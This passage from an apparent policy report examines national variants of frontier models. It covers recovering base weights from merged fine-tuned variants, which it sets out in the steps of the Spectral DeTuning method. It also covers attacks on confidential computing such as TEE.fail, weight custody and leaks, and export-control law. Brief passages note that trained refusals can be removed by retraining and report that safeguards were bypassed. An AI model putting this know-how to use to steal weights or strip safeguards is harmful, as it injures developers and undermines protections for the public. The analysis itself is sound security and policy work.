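Continued pretraining on a national language probably changes the weights the most. In *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model on 200,000 Tibetan texts and then fine-tuned it on 50,000 examples. By their measure, the first stage changed the weights about six times as much as the second. The largest changes were in the table that turns tokens into numbers and in the final layer, which is used to predict the next token. This pattern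 is less striking than it looks, because those are the largest matrices in the model and the measure adds up changes across a whole matrix. A Tibetan version of a frontier model would almost certainly still count as a copy. It would be better at Tibetan than its base and perhaps slightly worse at some other things.

### Rebuilding the original from several variants

The file of a merged variant contains only the sums, so a thief with one variant has no obvious way to separate the base weights from the adapter's changes. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) showed that someone with several merged variants of the same model can recover its original weights. The thief doesn't need the separate adapters, because each variant is the same W plus a low-rank matrix.

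An invented example, a matrix with three rows and three columns, shows why this helps. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent rows from which one can build all the others, so a change to a single row has rank 1. Suppose variant A changes the first row of the original, B the second and C the third.

| | Original (hidden) | Variant A | Variant B | Variant C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2, 5, 1 | 5, 5, 2 | 2, 5, 1 | 2, 5, 1 |
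| Row 2 | 4, 3, 6 | 4, 3, 6 | 4, 5, 5 | 4, 3, 6 |
| Row 3 | 7, 1, 2 | 7, 1, 2 | 7, 1, 2 | 8, 2, 6 |

A thief who has only A and B can see that they differ in rows 1 and 2. The original has row 1 of B and row 2 of A, but a matrix with row 1 of A and row 2 of B would fit just as well, because each variant would also differ from it by one row. Variant C lets the thief tell the two candidates apart, because its row 1 matches B's and its row 2 matches A's. The original is then the only matrix that differs from all three variants by a change of rank 1.

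Real adapters alter every row at once, so the thief can't just pick the version of each row that appears most often. But the rows of each change are still mixtures of a few patterns, perhaps 16 or 64 of them in a matrix with thousands of rows. Horwitz and colleagues search for the one matrix that leaves a low-rank remainder when they subtract it from each variant. Their method, Spectral DeTuning, works on each matrix separately:

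1. Average the variants to get a first guess at the original.
2. Subtract the guess from each variant, and keep only the strongest patterns in the remainder, up to the rank of the adapter. This is the estimate of that variant's adapter.
3. Subtract each estimated adapter from its variant and average the results to get a better guess.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the guess stops changing.

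Starting with rank 1 and raising it whenever progress stalled made the search faster and more accurate. On the image generator Stable Diffusion, the search recovered more than 95% of the layers to high precision, compared with under 40% without this schedule. The thief doesn't need to know the adapters' ranks in advance. Subtracting one variant from another cancels W and leaves a matrix whose rank is at most the sum of the two adapters' ranks. With enough such pairs, the researchers worked out every rank correctly in hundreds of trials. The thief can also use this subtraction to detect a variant of a different base model, because the difference then has full rank.

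Recovering the model doesn't require training data or even running the model. The core of the program is about eight lines long, and the program recovered a 7-billion-weight model in under five minutes on a cluster of ordinary gaming graphics cards, which is very little effort by the standard of the test.

### How accurate the recovery was

Horwitz and colleagues made or collected four sets of 15 model variants and drew random subsets from them. One set came from a vision model that classifies images, and another consisted of Stable Diffusion adapters that hobbyists had published online. The other two came from Mistral-7B, an open language model, one after supervised fine-tuning and the other after preference training.

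The table gives the average error in the recovered weights on a logarithmic scale, where each decrease of 1 means a squared error ten times smaller.

| Model | Variants used | Error of a single variant | Error of the variants' average | Error after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision model | 5 | −4.6 | −5.2 | −15.9 |
| Stable Diffusion | 5 | −6.9 | −7.5 | −17.8 |
| Mistral-7B, supervised | 12 | −8.7 | −9.3 | −16.5 |
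| Mistral-7B, preference-trained | 8 | −9.9 | −10.8 | −22.1 |

In the last case, a typical weight was off by about one hundred-billionth, far too small a difference to record in the 16-bit formats that models commonly use. The recovered models also behaved like the originals. On a scale where 0 means two images look identical, images from a single Stable Diffusion variant differed from the original model's by 0.51, and those from the recovered model by 0.009. The recovered Mistral models gave answers very close to those of the original.

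Simple averaging barely helped. If the twelve supervised Mistral variants had changed the weights in unrelated ways, averaging them would have cut the squared error about twelvefold. It fell only about fourfold, which suggests that the changes partly pointed in the same direction. The researchers made each variant from a random 80% of the same data, so some overlap would not be surprising, and the full method succeeded anyway.

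National variants might overlap in ways that make it harder for a thief to recover the base model by comparing them. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) finds that 500 Mistral-7B adapters for different tasks shared most of their information in 16 or fewer directions. Changes that share directions can still differ, so recovery may still work. But if every variant contained exactly the same change, comparing them could not separate that change from the base.

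### Where the method stops working

Recovery needs several variants, and more of them as the rank of the adapters rises. Five variants of the vision model were enough at rank 16, but in one test at rank 32 they left an error of −4.8, hardly better than with a single variant. Six Stable Diffusion variants with ranks from 8 to 100 still gave a fairly accurate result. The researchers expect later methods to need fewer variants.

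The largest model Horwitz and colleagues tested had 7 billion weights, less than a hundredth of the trillion assumed here for a frontier model. Size alone is unlikely to protect a frontier model, since the method treats each matrix separately and the work is easy to divide among many machines. Quantisation might be a better obstacle. If a developer rounded the weights of each merged variant separately, the rounding errors would differ between variants and would not be low-rank. Horwitz and colleagues report no test of this, and a thief might still recover a base model about as accurate as the rounded variants.

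More importantly, the method works only on merged LoRA variants. Horwitz and colleagues say full fine-tuning is probably the hardest case and leave it open. Other results support this view. When Liu and colleagues replaced the difference between Llama 2 and its chat version with a rank-16 approximation, the model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 23% to 5%, and even a rank-128 approximation reached only 12%. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changes from reinforcement learning had nearly full rank, although they touched few weights. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026), however, shows one matrix of a small Llama model where the difference contained 30 strong patterns and 3,042 that looked like noise. So full fine-tuning may contain some low-rank structure that a better method could exploit, but nobody seems to have recovered an original from fully fine-tuned variants.

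In 2024 Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence against Spectral DeTuning, their method for recovering a model's original weights from its fine-tuned variants. There has been little follow-up work, and *LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) still treats the method as the state of the art. Ahn's team, mostly from Samsung, developed a defence that moves the few strongest patterns in each matrix of the base model into the adapter, then withholds part of the adapter as a key in secure hardware. The stored base produces nonsense by itself, but an authorised user gets exactly the intended variant. In tests of this defence on Stable Diffusion, Spectral DeTuning failed to recover the original even from many variants.

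The defence adds less than 1% to the computation, but a national variant that used it would still count as a base copy. Anyone with the files and the key can run the complete tuned model, and so has nearly all the base model's abilities without seeing the exact original. The scheme assumes that nobody steals the key or reads it from the hardware. Further training may also make the stored base more useful. After fine-tuning on 100,000 examples, it regained about three-quarters of the score it had lost on a test of whether pictures match their captions, though Ahn and colleagues stress that it remained well below the original.

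### What rebuilding adds for a thief

A thief with one complete national variant already has what amounts to a copy of the original model, so recovering the exact original would add fairly little. It might remove a political slant or restore abilities that the tuning had damaged. *Spectral Unforgetting* describes a repair of that kind that needs no further training, but the method uses the difference between the variant and the original, so it requires both. A thief who has only the variant can retrain it instead, which is usually cheap.

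Sakamoto and colleagues, at Apple, have tried to make such retraining harder by replacing a part of every layer with a much deeper network that gives nearly the same outputs. The model takes about as long to run as before, but training it requires far more memory because the intermediate results from every step of the deeper network have to be kept. In experiments on Qwen models, none of the attacks they tried made adaptation easy again. A national variant protected this way would still be a base copy, since a thief could run it at once, but it would be harder to change.

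The method of Horwitz and colleagues recovers only the model from which the variants were tuned. They had tuned Mistral from its raw pretrained version, so recovery undid the safety training. National variants would normally be tuned from the developer's finished general model, so a thief who combined the Emirati variant with several others would get that model, including its refusals. If the developer had first made a common edition for governments and tuned every national variant from it, the thief would get only the government edition.

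The raw pretrained model would be less valuable to a thief than one might expect. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) finds that fixing the first two tokens of a raw model's answer can bring its reasoning close to that of its counterpart after reinforcement learning. If so, the two have similar abilities, and the finished model is easier to use. However, *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) finds raw models better at imitating the spread of opinions in a human population, which might interest a propagandist. Raw models also lack trained refusals, but a thief can usually remove those from the finished model.

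A thief can approximate raw behaviour too. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) reports that further training that works against a model's post-training quickly moves the model back towards its pretraining distribution. In August 2025 the researcher Jack Morris published a version of gpt-oss-20b that again behaved much like a raw model (VentureBeat, *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base*, 2025). Morris said he had recovered the pattern of the raw model's outputs, with some error, but did not claim to have recovered the original weights.

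Rebuilding the base model would matter most if the developer had deliberately made the national variants weaker. If OpenAI trained its strong model with an adapter to withhold certain skills, then merged the adapter into the model, the skills would probably still be in the weights. Each government or data-centre operator would hold a restricted model, and anyone who collected enough of them might be able to recover the unrestricted one. If OpenAI instead supplied a smaller model to places it considered too risky for its best one, there would be nothing stronger to rebuild.

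## Who holds the weights of a national variant

A thief can steal a national variant only from someone who has the files, and the government the developer made it for may not have them. A minister who says the country has its own model could mean that the country holds the files, controls the keys that decrypt them, owns the model, has an exclusive right to use it, or has the power to retrain or delete it.

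Each of these can belong to a different party. In the invented example below, an American developer has tuned its model for the Latvian courts.

| What someone holds | Who holds it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Custody of the files | A telecoms company with a data centre in Riga | Copy, move or destroy the disks |
| Decryption keys | A cloud company that runs the key server | Decide which machines can read the files |
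| Ownership | The developer | Sue over unauthorised copying |
| Exclusive right of use | The justice ministry | Use the variant and keep others from using it |
| Power to retrain or delete | A contractor with the administrator's account | Change how the variant behaves, or erase it |

The minister's claim would be true, although nobody in the ministry could run the model on another machine. Ownership and exclusive use are legal rights, which help in a contract dispute but do not hinder an intelligence service. The risk of theft depends mostly on who stores the weights and who holds the keys. To run the model, a spy would need both the encrypted files, perhaps by bribing a technician at the telecoms company, and the key, perhaps by breaking into the key server.

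With an account that has the right permissions, the contractor could train away the model's refusals without direct access to the weights, regardless of who is legally responsible for the modified model. It could also delete the variant, but perhaps not every copy, because the telecoms company may have backups.

### When the developer or a cloud company has the files

In the simplest arrangement, the developer stores the variant's weights and serves the model over the internet. OpenAI probably did this with its Japanese GPT-4, which it planned to offer through its API, the hosted service for programmers. The customer gets little more than the right to use the model. When the developer retires the base model, it normally retires the variants tuned from it too.

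Even then, the machines may belong to another company. Buck mentions in *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Collaborate to Advance Agentic and Physical AI* that OpenAI runs some of its most demanding workloads, including for ChatGPT, on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud. OpenAI's weights are therefore in a competitor's data centers, although OpenAI presumably controls access to the weights.

A government can also tune a closed model through a cloud company it already uses. The three largest cloud companies offer similar terms, according to Microsoft's documentation, AWS's *Encryption of custom models* and Google Cloud's general terms from December 2025.

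| | Microsoft Azure | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the tuned model | Microsoft | AWS | Google |
| Who may use it | Only the customer | The customer and accounts it permits | The customer and anyone it authorises |
| Can the customer download it? | Not where Microsoft hosts the model as a service | AWS describes copying within its service, but no download | Apparently not |
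| Can the customer delete it? | Yes | Yes | Yes, at least for adapters |
| Can the customer use its own encryption key? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

On Azure, Microsoft runs OpenAI's models separately from OpenAI's own services. OpenAI can't see the customer's prompts, the answers or the training data. Other customers can't use a customer's tuned model, but Microsoft still holds it. Authorised Microsoft employees may also read requests that the company's systems flag as possible abuse, unless the customer has an exemption.

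On Bedrock, a customer's own encryption key gives it limited control over its tuned model. The customer creates the key in AWS's key service and grants Bedrock permission to use it. If the customer withdraws that permission, AWS can no longer decrypt the model. A ministry can therefore disable its own variant, though it relies on AWS's key service to enforce the withdrawal. It can't run the model elsewhere because it never receives the encrypted files. The base model remains available to other customers.

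Google separates the customer's adapter from the base weights more clearly. An older Google Cloud white paper describes how Google trains adapters in a separate project for each customer, on machines that load the frozen base weights. The customer controls the adapter's encryption and can delete the adapter. The base weights stay in an environment that Google runs.

Under Google's terms, ownership of a tuned model depends on how it is classified. Google Cloud claims all intellectual property in a "Fine-Tuned Google Model", but does not claim a "Customer Adapter Model" to the extent that it contains no existing Google property. A tuned Gemini could arguably be both, since the sample code in Google Cloud's *Fine-tune Gemini using custom settings for advanced use cases* includes a setting for adapter size. A government that wants to own the result of tuning on its data should settle this in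 its contract, though owning the adapter would not let it run Gemini.

Rules on exporting tuned models also suggest that the provider keeps the weights. According to Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, a reference page for programmers, customers can choose an output folder for a tuning job only if the model is open source. In 2024, Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* ruled out downloads of models tuned through its hosted service. Google's terms leave room for exceptions, because they license any exported tuned model as software "where permitted".

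The EU Data Act gives European customers the right to switch cloud providers, and Google's terms set out a process for moving their data and digital assets. That right probably doesn't let them take a tuned Gemini model with them, because the Act excludes material covered by the provider's own intellectual property. A European ministry could still take its training examples to a competitor and use them to tune another model.

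### OpenAI's models in the Emirates

Since August 2026 OpenAI has offered to run its models inside the United Arab Emirates. *OpenAI rolls out free data residency service for business users* (Cabral, 2025) describes an earlier service that let Emirati organisations store their data in the country. The newer service, called inference residency, also generates answers on chips there. tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live* reports that only the United States and Europe had the same option.

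A chip can't generate an answer without the weights, so at least one running copy of an OpenAI model must be in the Emirates. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* covers only where customers' content is located, not who has access to the weights. In 2025 OpenAI promised encryption and hardware safeguards, which suggests that it keeps the encryption keys. A partner could still own the building and the machines, which would give it physical custody of the weights.

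The service leaves the country dependent on OpenAI, which may still use systems outside the Emirates to handle logins, route requests and perform tasks such as extracting text from uploaded files. If OpenAI cut the connections to those systems, the chips in Abu Dhabi would probably be of little use to the customer, even with the weights already loaded.

The Emirati service has also lagged behind the global one. In August, OpenAI offered only GPT-5.2 there, although the newer GPT-5.6 family was available elsewhere. By late November the Emirates had GPT-5.6 but still lacked some features, such as agents that a whole workspace can share. OpenAI has not explained the delay. It may have been waiting for suitable machines or wanted more confidence in the site before sending a newer model. For a time, anyone who stole weights in the Emirates would have got an older model than they could have stolen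 in the United States.

### How encrypted memory and attestation work

A developer that sends weights to a partner's data centre can encrypt the files on disk, but ordinary chips need the decrypted weights to run the model. Microsoft, for example, promises to encrypt tuned models at rest only while they are not deployed. Confidential computing is designed to protect the model while it runs.

The first part is encrypted memory. The processor encrypts data before sending it to the memory chips, using a key that should never leave the processor. An administrator who controls the operating system, or a technician who reads the memory directly, should see only scrambled data. Graphics chips vary in how they protect memory. Nvidia's H100 blocks outside access to the memory inside its package but does not encrypt it, though tapping it there is difficult.

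The second part is attestation, which lets the developer check a distant machine before trusting it with the weights. In a typical arrangement:

1. The partner stores the encrypted weights, while the developer keeps the key on its own server.
2. As the machine starts, its chips record a fingerprint of the software they load. Any change to the software changes the fingerprint.
3. The developer's server sends a random number. The chips sign that number and the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built into them.
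4. The server checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software.
5. If everything matches, the server sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected part of that machine can read.

The random number prevents the partner from replaying an old report from an unmodified machine. If the partner installs a program that copies the weights, the fingerprint changes and the server withholds the key.

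Vendors present this as protection for both sides. The Paypers says it protects the customer's prompts and training data as well as the owner's model, and Buck writes that even the infrastructure's operators can't see or alter the customer's data. But the two sides face different risks. A government that puts its data on a foreign company's machine mostly worries about that company's administrators, while a developer that puts its weights in a foreign data centre has to worry about people who can open the machine and work on it for weeks.

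Encrypted memory is weakest against an attacker with physical access to the server. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's memory module and its circuit board, and recorded the encrypted traffic. Intel's and AMD's processors always encrypted the same data at the same memory address in the same way, so the researchers could recognise patterns and work out secrets, including the keys that sign attestation reports. With such a key, an attacker can make an unprotected machine look like a protected one, and the developer's server would send it the decryption key. The researchers showed that the attack could also undermine the attestation of Nvidia's graphics chips. Neither Intel nor AMD promises that its products will prevent physical attacks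 of this kind.

Other failures do not require opening the machine. Attestation shows which software is running, but an approved program can still contain a flaw that leaks the weights. The partner can also use the model's answers to train another model (distillation). Above all, the technology protects the weights from being copied, but an authorised user, such as a surveillance agency, can misuse the model without copying them.

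### Gemini on other companies' machines

Google relies on confidential computing to place Gemini on hardware it doesn't own. Cirrascale (2026), a San Diego cloud company, announced in April that it would offer Gemini in its data centres, either connected to Google or fully isolated. VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) describes the product as a Dell machine with eight Nvidia chips. Either Cirrascale or the customer can own the machine, and it can also be installed in the customer's building.

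Dave Driggers, Cirrascale's chief executive, told VentureBeat that the machine keeps the model only in memory that loses its contents without power. If anyone tampers with the machine, he said, it shuts down, records the violation and has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. Driggers also sees a market in smaller countries where Google has no data centre and the law requires data to stay in the country. The machine would suit many governments that want a national variant.

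These are a seller's claims, and they do not rule out an attack like TEE.fail. Driggers also said that the machine runs "full blown Gemini" with nothing missing. But *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) announced the same day that the latest Gemini Flash models were available on such hardware. Flash is Google's line of faster, cheaper models, so a stolen machine might not contain Google's most capable model.

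If the model exists only in memory, a power cut erases it. Driggers said that the machine needs a private connection to Google to load a new version, and that Cirrascale can replace the whole machine for customers who never allow a connection. He did not explain how an isolated machine recovers after losing power. If it needs help from Google or Cirrascale each time, a government that bought it for independence would still depend on those companies.

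### Licensed copies, and the Miqu leak

A developer can instead license the weights to a partner that runs the model itself. Takane, a Japanese model from the technology company Fujitsu, seems to be an example. Fujitsu launched it in September 2024 with the Canadian developer Cohere. Fujitsu adapted Cohere's Command R+ model for Japanese and offered it to companies and public bodies that wanted to run it in private environments.

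The companies did not publish their licence, so it is uncertain how they divided the rights. Fujitsu almost certainly has the weights, because in 2025 it announced that it had compressed Takane to one bit per weight, which is impossible without them. Takane's customers may have copies too, depending on who runs their private environments.

The arrangement was less risky for Cohere than it would be for OpenAI or Anthropic, because Cohere had already published the weights of the base model, Command R+, for non-commercial research. Stealing Takane would have exposed Fujitsu's additions and perhaps broken a licence, but it would not have revealed a secret frontier model.

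In January 2024, a customer's copy of a model from the French developer Mistral leaked when an anonymous account uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name Miqu. The model had 70 billion weights and came in several quantised versions, with roughly two to five bits per weight. Users soon noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's commercial models.

A few days later Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that the model was Mistral's. He wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer, which he did not name, had leaked it. According to Mensch, it was an old model that Mistral had retrained from Meta's open Llama 2 and distributed "quite openly" so it could start working with selected customers. He left a comment suggesting that the uploader consider crediting Mistral, rather than demanding that Hugging Face remove the files.

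Mensch also said that the leaked version carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can identify a copy. This may have helped Mistral find the source, but it did not stop the copies from spreading. Although the files were quantised, hobbyists converted them back to a 16-bit format and used them to make new variants.

The Miqu leak is limited evidence of how well customers protect weights, because by Mensch's account Mistral had taken few precautions. A government that held GPT weights would presumably guard them better than an early customer guarded an old model. But the leak happened without a spy or a technical attack. One of the customer's employees had access to files that worked anywhere and were apparently kept private mainly by a contract.

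### Isolated government networks

The most sensitive government work is done on networks with no internet connection. According to *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* (Shirodkar, 2025), the United States government has authorised the disconnected version of Google Distributed Cloud for Secret and Top Secret work.

A developer has to leave much of the security to the customer, as the contract for that version shows. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* require customers to limit access to staff who need it, keep access logs and restrict external storage devices. Customers must also lock the rooms, escort visitors, track every disk that holds a model, and tell Google promptly if an outsider gains access. They must control who can "copy, download, backup, write to, or modify" the models, which suggests that some of their own staff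 can do these things, though perhaps only with encrypted files.

Most of the security duties require only "reasonable" measures, and the terms set no standard for resisting a foreign intelligence service. The terms treat an exported tuned model as software and let the customer keep a reasonable number of backup copies. If the export contains all of the model's weights, anyone who can decrypt a backup has a copy of the base model.

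Google Cloud may suspend a customer that breaks the security rules, and the customer must delete everything when the contract ends. But Google says it cannot shut down the disconnected version remotely, so it can enforce a suspension only by telling the customer to stop. Google could also withhold updates or go to court, but it couldn't see whether the customer had complied.

American developers have gone furthest with their own government. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security agencies, which it said agencies at the highest level were already using. Claude Gov is a national variant because Anthropic adapted it to refuse less often when working with classified material, to understand intelligence and defence documents better, and to handle languages that matter to the agencies. Anthropic restricts it to people who work in classified environments,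 but its announcement did not explain who stores the weights or controls the keys.

In January 2025, OpenAI announced an agreement with Los Alamos National Laboratory under which it would work with Microsoft to install one of its o-series reasoning models on Venado, the laboratory's supercomputer. Scientists at two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share the supercomputer, which Los Alamos planned to run on a classified network. The model was a general one rather than a national variant, but installing it put closed weights on a government-owned machine.

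These cases show that developers will place weights on government networks, but under conditions that are hard to reproduce abroad. Staff at Los Alamos have security clearances and face prison under American law if they leak secrets, and the laboratory has guarded nuclear weapon designs for decades. The American government also regulates OpenAI and would help it respond to a theft. OpenAI could not rely on a foreign partner's courts or intelligence services in the same way, even if the partner had excellent guards.

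### Should the partner hold the weights?

A government can make a good case for holding the weights of a variant trained on state records. The variant may reveal some of what it was trained on, so leaving its weights abroad could put those records at risk. American courts can also order American companies to hand over data they control, even if it is stored in another country. A ministry that has promised to keep health records under its own country's law therefore has reason to object to an American company holding the weights.

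A government could hold the part of a national variant that came from the state's data without holding the base model. If the variant uses an adapter, the government could store the adapter under its own key while the developer kept control of the base weights. The adapter and base weights would be combined only inside a machine that both sides had checked by attestation. For a fully fine-tuned model, the government could instead store a file of the differences between the tuned and base weights. In either case, the government would still have to trust the machine.

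A country's investment is a weaker argument for giving it the weights. The Emirates agreed to match their local project with investment in the United States, and Albergotti reports that MGX, an investment firm backed by G42, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025. But shareholders do not normally get a company's trade secrets, and a country that pays for a data centre gets computing capacity. If OpenAI left, the owner could still run open models on the same chips. A partner that pays billions has a strong claim to guaranteed service and good notice before it ends, but not obviously to the weights.

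Continuity of service is the hardest concern for a developer to answer. If courts and hospitals come to depend on a national variant, withdrawing it could do real harm, and the US government, rather than the developer, might make that decision. As long as the developer controls the keys, it can shut the model off, even if the machine is in the partner's capital. The partner government can remove that ability only by gaining the power to run the model without the developer's consent.

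That is also the power a developer has most reason to refuse. If a government ran the model alone, OpenAI could do little to enforce its ban on persecution and mass surveillance. The risk of theft also grows, because the weights could be stolen through the partner's employees, contractors or visitors. The partner may also work with competitors, as Saudi Arabia's Humain does with the Chinese developer MiniMax.

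Some governments would say they protect secrets better than a technology company does, and they may well be right. But the developer keeps its own copies, so a thief could still choose the easier target. Good security at the partner's site limits the added risk but doesn't make the developer's copies any safer.

No arrangement of keys can give the government full independence and the developer full control, but a time limit could ease the conflict. The machine could keep running for, say, 90 days after its last contact with the developer, which would give the government time to move essential services elsewhere. Or the two sides could split the key with a third party they both trust, so that any two of the three could unlock the model. The third party would decide what happened in a dispute. Both schemes depend on hardware that the government could attack, so they would suit a friendly government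 better than one the developer distrusts.

For most governments, a cheaper safeguard is to keep a backup open model tuned on the same national data. It would be less capable, but a court that needs summaries or a school that needs a tutor could manage with it for a while. A developer could also license an older closed model outright once it had published a similar model or its competitors had caught up. Neither option works for governments that need the newest abilities on a machine nobody else can switch off. In those cases, the developer has to decide whether it trusts the partner with the weights.

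## How export-control and AI law classify a fine-tuned version

A developer may need its own government's permission to send a model's weights to a foreign partner, even one it trusts. American export-control law can limit where the weights are sent, and the European Union's AI Act determines who is responsible for a model on the European market. Under both, a lot depends on whether the law treats a fine-tuned model as the same model as its base or as a new one with a new responsible party. The technical test for whether one model is a copy of another doesn't settle this, because lawmakers can use a different test, and in some places they have.

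### What the AI Diffusion Rule covered

The United States has made one attempt at a general rule for exporting AI weights, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports of civilian technology that also has military uses, issued it in the last days of the Biden administration. The bureau reasoned that a single diversion could put a model permanently in the wrong hands.

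The rule created category 4E091 for the parameters of "an artificial intelligence model trained utilizing 10²⁶ or more 'operations'", unless the developer had published them. Parameters are the values a model learns in training, including its weights. Operations are the individual calculations of training. The bureau used the number of operations as a stand-in for a model's ability, and accepted that better measures might be developed.

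A note to the category explains how to count training operations. Each weight takes about two operations when a token passes forward through the model, and four more when the training program works backwards to adjust the weight. Training N weights on D tokens therefore takes about 6 × N × D operations. If a model has a trillion weights and uses all of them for every token, its training reaches 10²⁶ operations after about 17 trillion tokens. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, so they can train on more text before reaching that total.

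The count also covered "any subsequent training, such as fine-tuning the pre-trained model". Because tuning could only raise the total, it could bring a model into the category but never take one out. For example, a base model trained with 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations fell just below the threshold, but a national variant tuned with another 2 × 10²⁴ would have crossed it. Quantisation made no difference, because the count depended on training and not on how many bits store the weights. Read literally, the definition of parameters would also include an adapter for a controlled model, although a thief could not run the adapter without the model.

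The rule went much further than the technical test on distillation. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single closed model, the exporter had to add the operations used to generate that data and to train the closed model to the model's total. A model of 8 billion weights distilled from a closed model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations would therefore also have fallen under 4E091, although it would usually have only part of the larger model's ability.

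The rule also covered weights that a company had trained outside the United States on advanced chips subject to American export controls. A note to that provision included any such model "further trained or modified via post-training techniques", such as fine-tuning and quantization. The bureau explained that the model would remain covered even if a company later tuned it on other equipment.

The rule was more lenient toward private variants of open models, which stayed outside 4E091 unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of a reference figure, whichever was higher. The reference figure appears to be the compute needed to match the best published model. The introduction to the rule gives the first threshold as 2 × 10²⁵, but the regulatory text would normally prevail. With 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, a country could train an open model with a trillion weights on about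 4 trillion more tokens and keep the result private without it becoming a controlled model.

### Where a controlled variant could go

Exporters needed a licence to send model weights classified under 4E091 anywhere in the world. The Commerce Department would normally approve applications for 18 places, including Japan, France and the United Kingdom, and refuse the rest. Estonia, Malta and the United Arab Emirates were not among the 18.

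As an exception, companies headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 countries could receive the weights without a licence almost anywhere except China and other countries under an American arms embargo, if they met certain security conditions. OpenAI could have kept a fine-tuned variant for its own use in Abu Dhabi, but to give the same file to G42 it would have needed a licence that Commerce expected to refuse. In this case, the need for a licence depended on who would hold the weights, regardless of any fine-tuning.

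The rule placed no new restrictions on using a model through an app or a hosted service. A foreign ministry could have tuned a controlled model through such a service, as long as the weights stayed with the developer. The Bureau of Industry and Security told cloud companies to ask customers from outside the 18 whether they meant to export any controlled model the companies helped them train.

### Why the rule no longer applies

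Companies never had to follow any of this in practice. In May 2025, two days before the compliance date, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule. But the text remained in the federal regulations, and a year later GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded in its decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect.

Commerce formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), confirms that the repeal removed 4E091. An investment newsletter, Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026), lists smaller deletions, including the section on foreign-produced weights and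 the definition of "model weights."

The control list no longer has a category specifically for model weights. The November rule instead adds controls on chips and data centres. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, unless the chips go to a company headquartered in the United States. A Brazilian ministry that wanted to run a national variant on its own machines would therefore generally need American permission for the chips.

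Export law still limits who developers can send weights to. It restricts dealings with particular recipients, such as foreign military intelligence services, and the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter.

### The June 2026 letters

Commerce regularly uses such letters to stop chip companies from supplying particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that these private letters are called "is-informed" letters because they inform a company that it needs a licence.

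On June 12, 2026, Commerce imposed a far broader licence requirement on Anthropic. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of its Fable and Mythos models. A reexport moves an item from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes who has it or what they use it for within a foreign country. The requirement covered every foreign person anywhere, including those Anthropic employed in the United States.

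The letter reportedly followed a warning from another American company that researchers had bypassed the models' safeguards and could use the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other models shared them. It could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone.

On June 26 Commerce exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) records that Commerce withdrew the whole directive on June 30, after 18 days.

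Commerce based the first letter on its power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and on a regulation about foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown considers both uses novel. If Commerce meant to control the models themselves, not just their weights or source code, it was doing so for the first time. The military intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality.

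The letter also treated use over the internet as an export, which contradicted what Commerce had told companies for years. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains the older position that foreigners can use software on an American server without an export taking place, as long as they can't download it and don't receive code, a software licence key or controlled technology. The November rule narrows that position for computing power but does not abandon it.

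An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing partly that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The courts may never decide whether it had, because the directive is no longer in force. Congress was meanwhile considering a bill to let Commerce regulate remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought Commerce lacked that power. We can therefore infer little from the episode about what the law allows, though it is good evidence of what a government can do at short notice.

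### If the partner already has the weights

Neither June letter is known to have dealt with a national variant, so the effect on one has to be inferred. Suppose Commerce sent the developer a similar letter about the base model of the invented Latvian courts variant, whose files are in a telecoms company's data centre in Riga.

The letter might not clearly cover the variant. The AI Diffusion Rule explicitly included tuned versions, but a letter might only name a model. A cautious developer would assume the letter covered the variant, because the variant would have nearly all the same abilities and the government would be concerned about those abilities.

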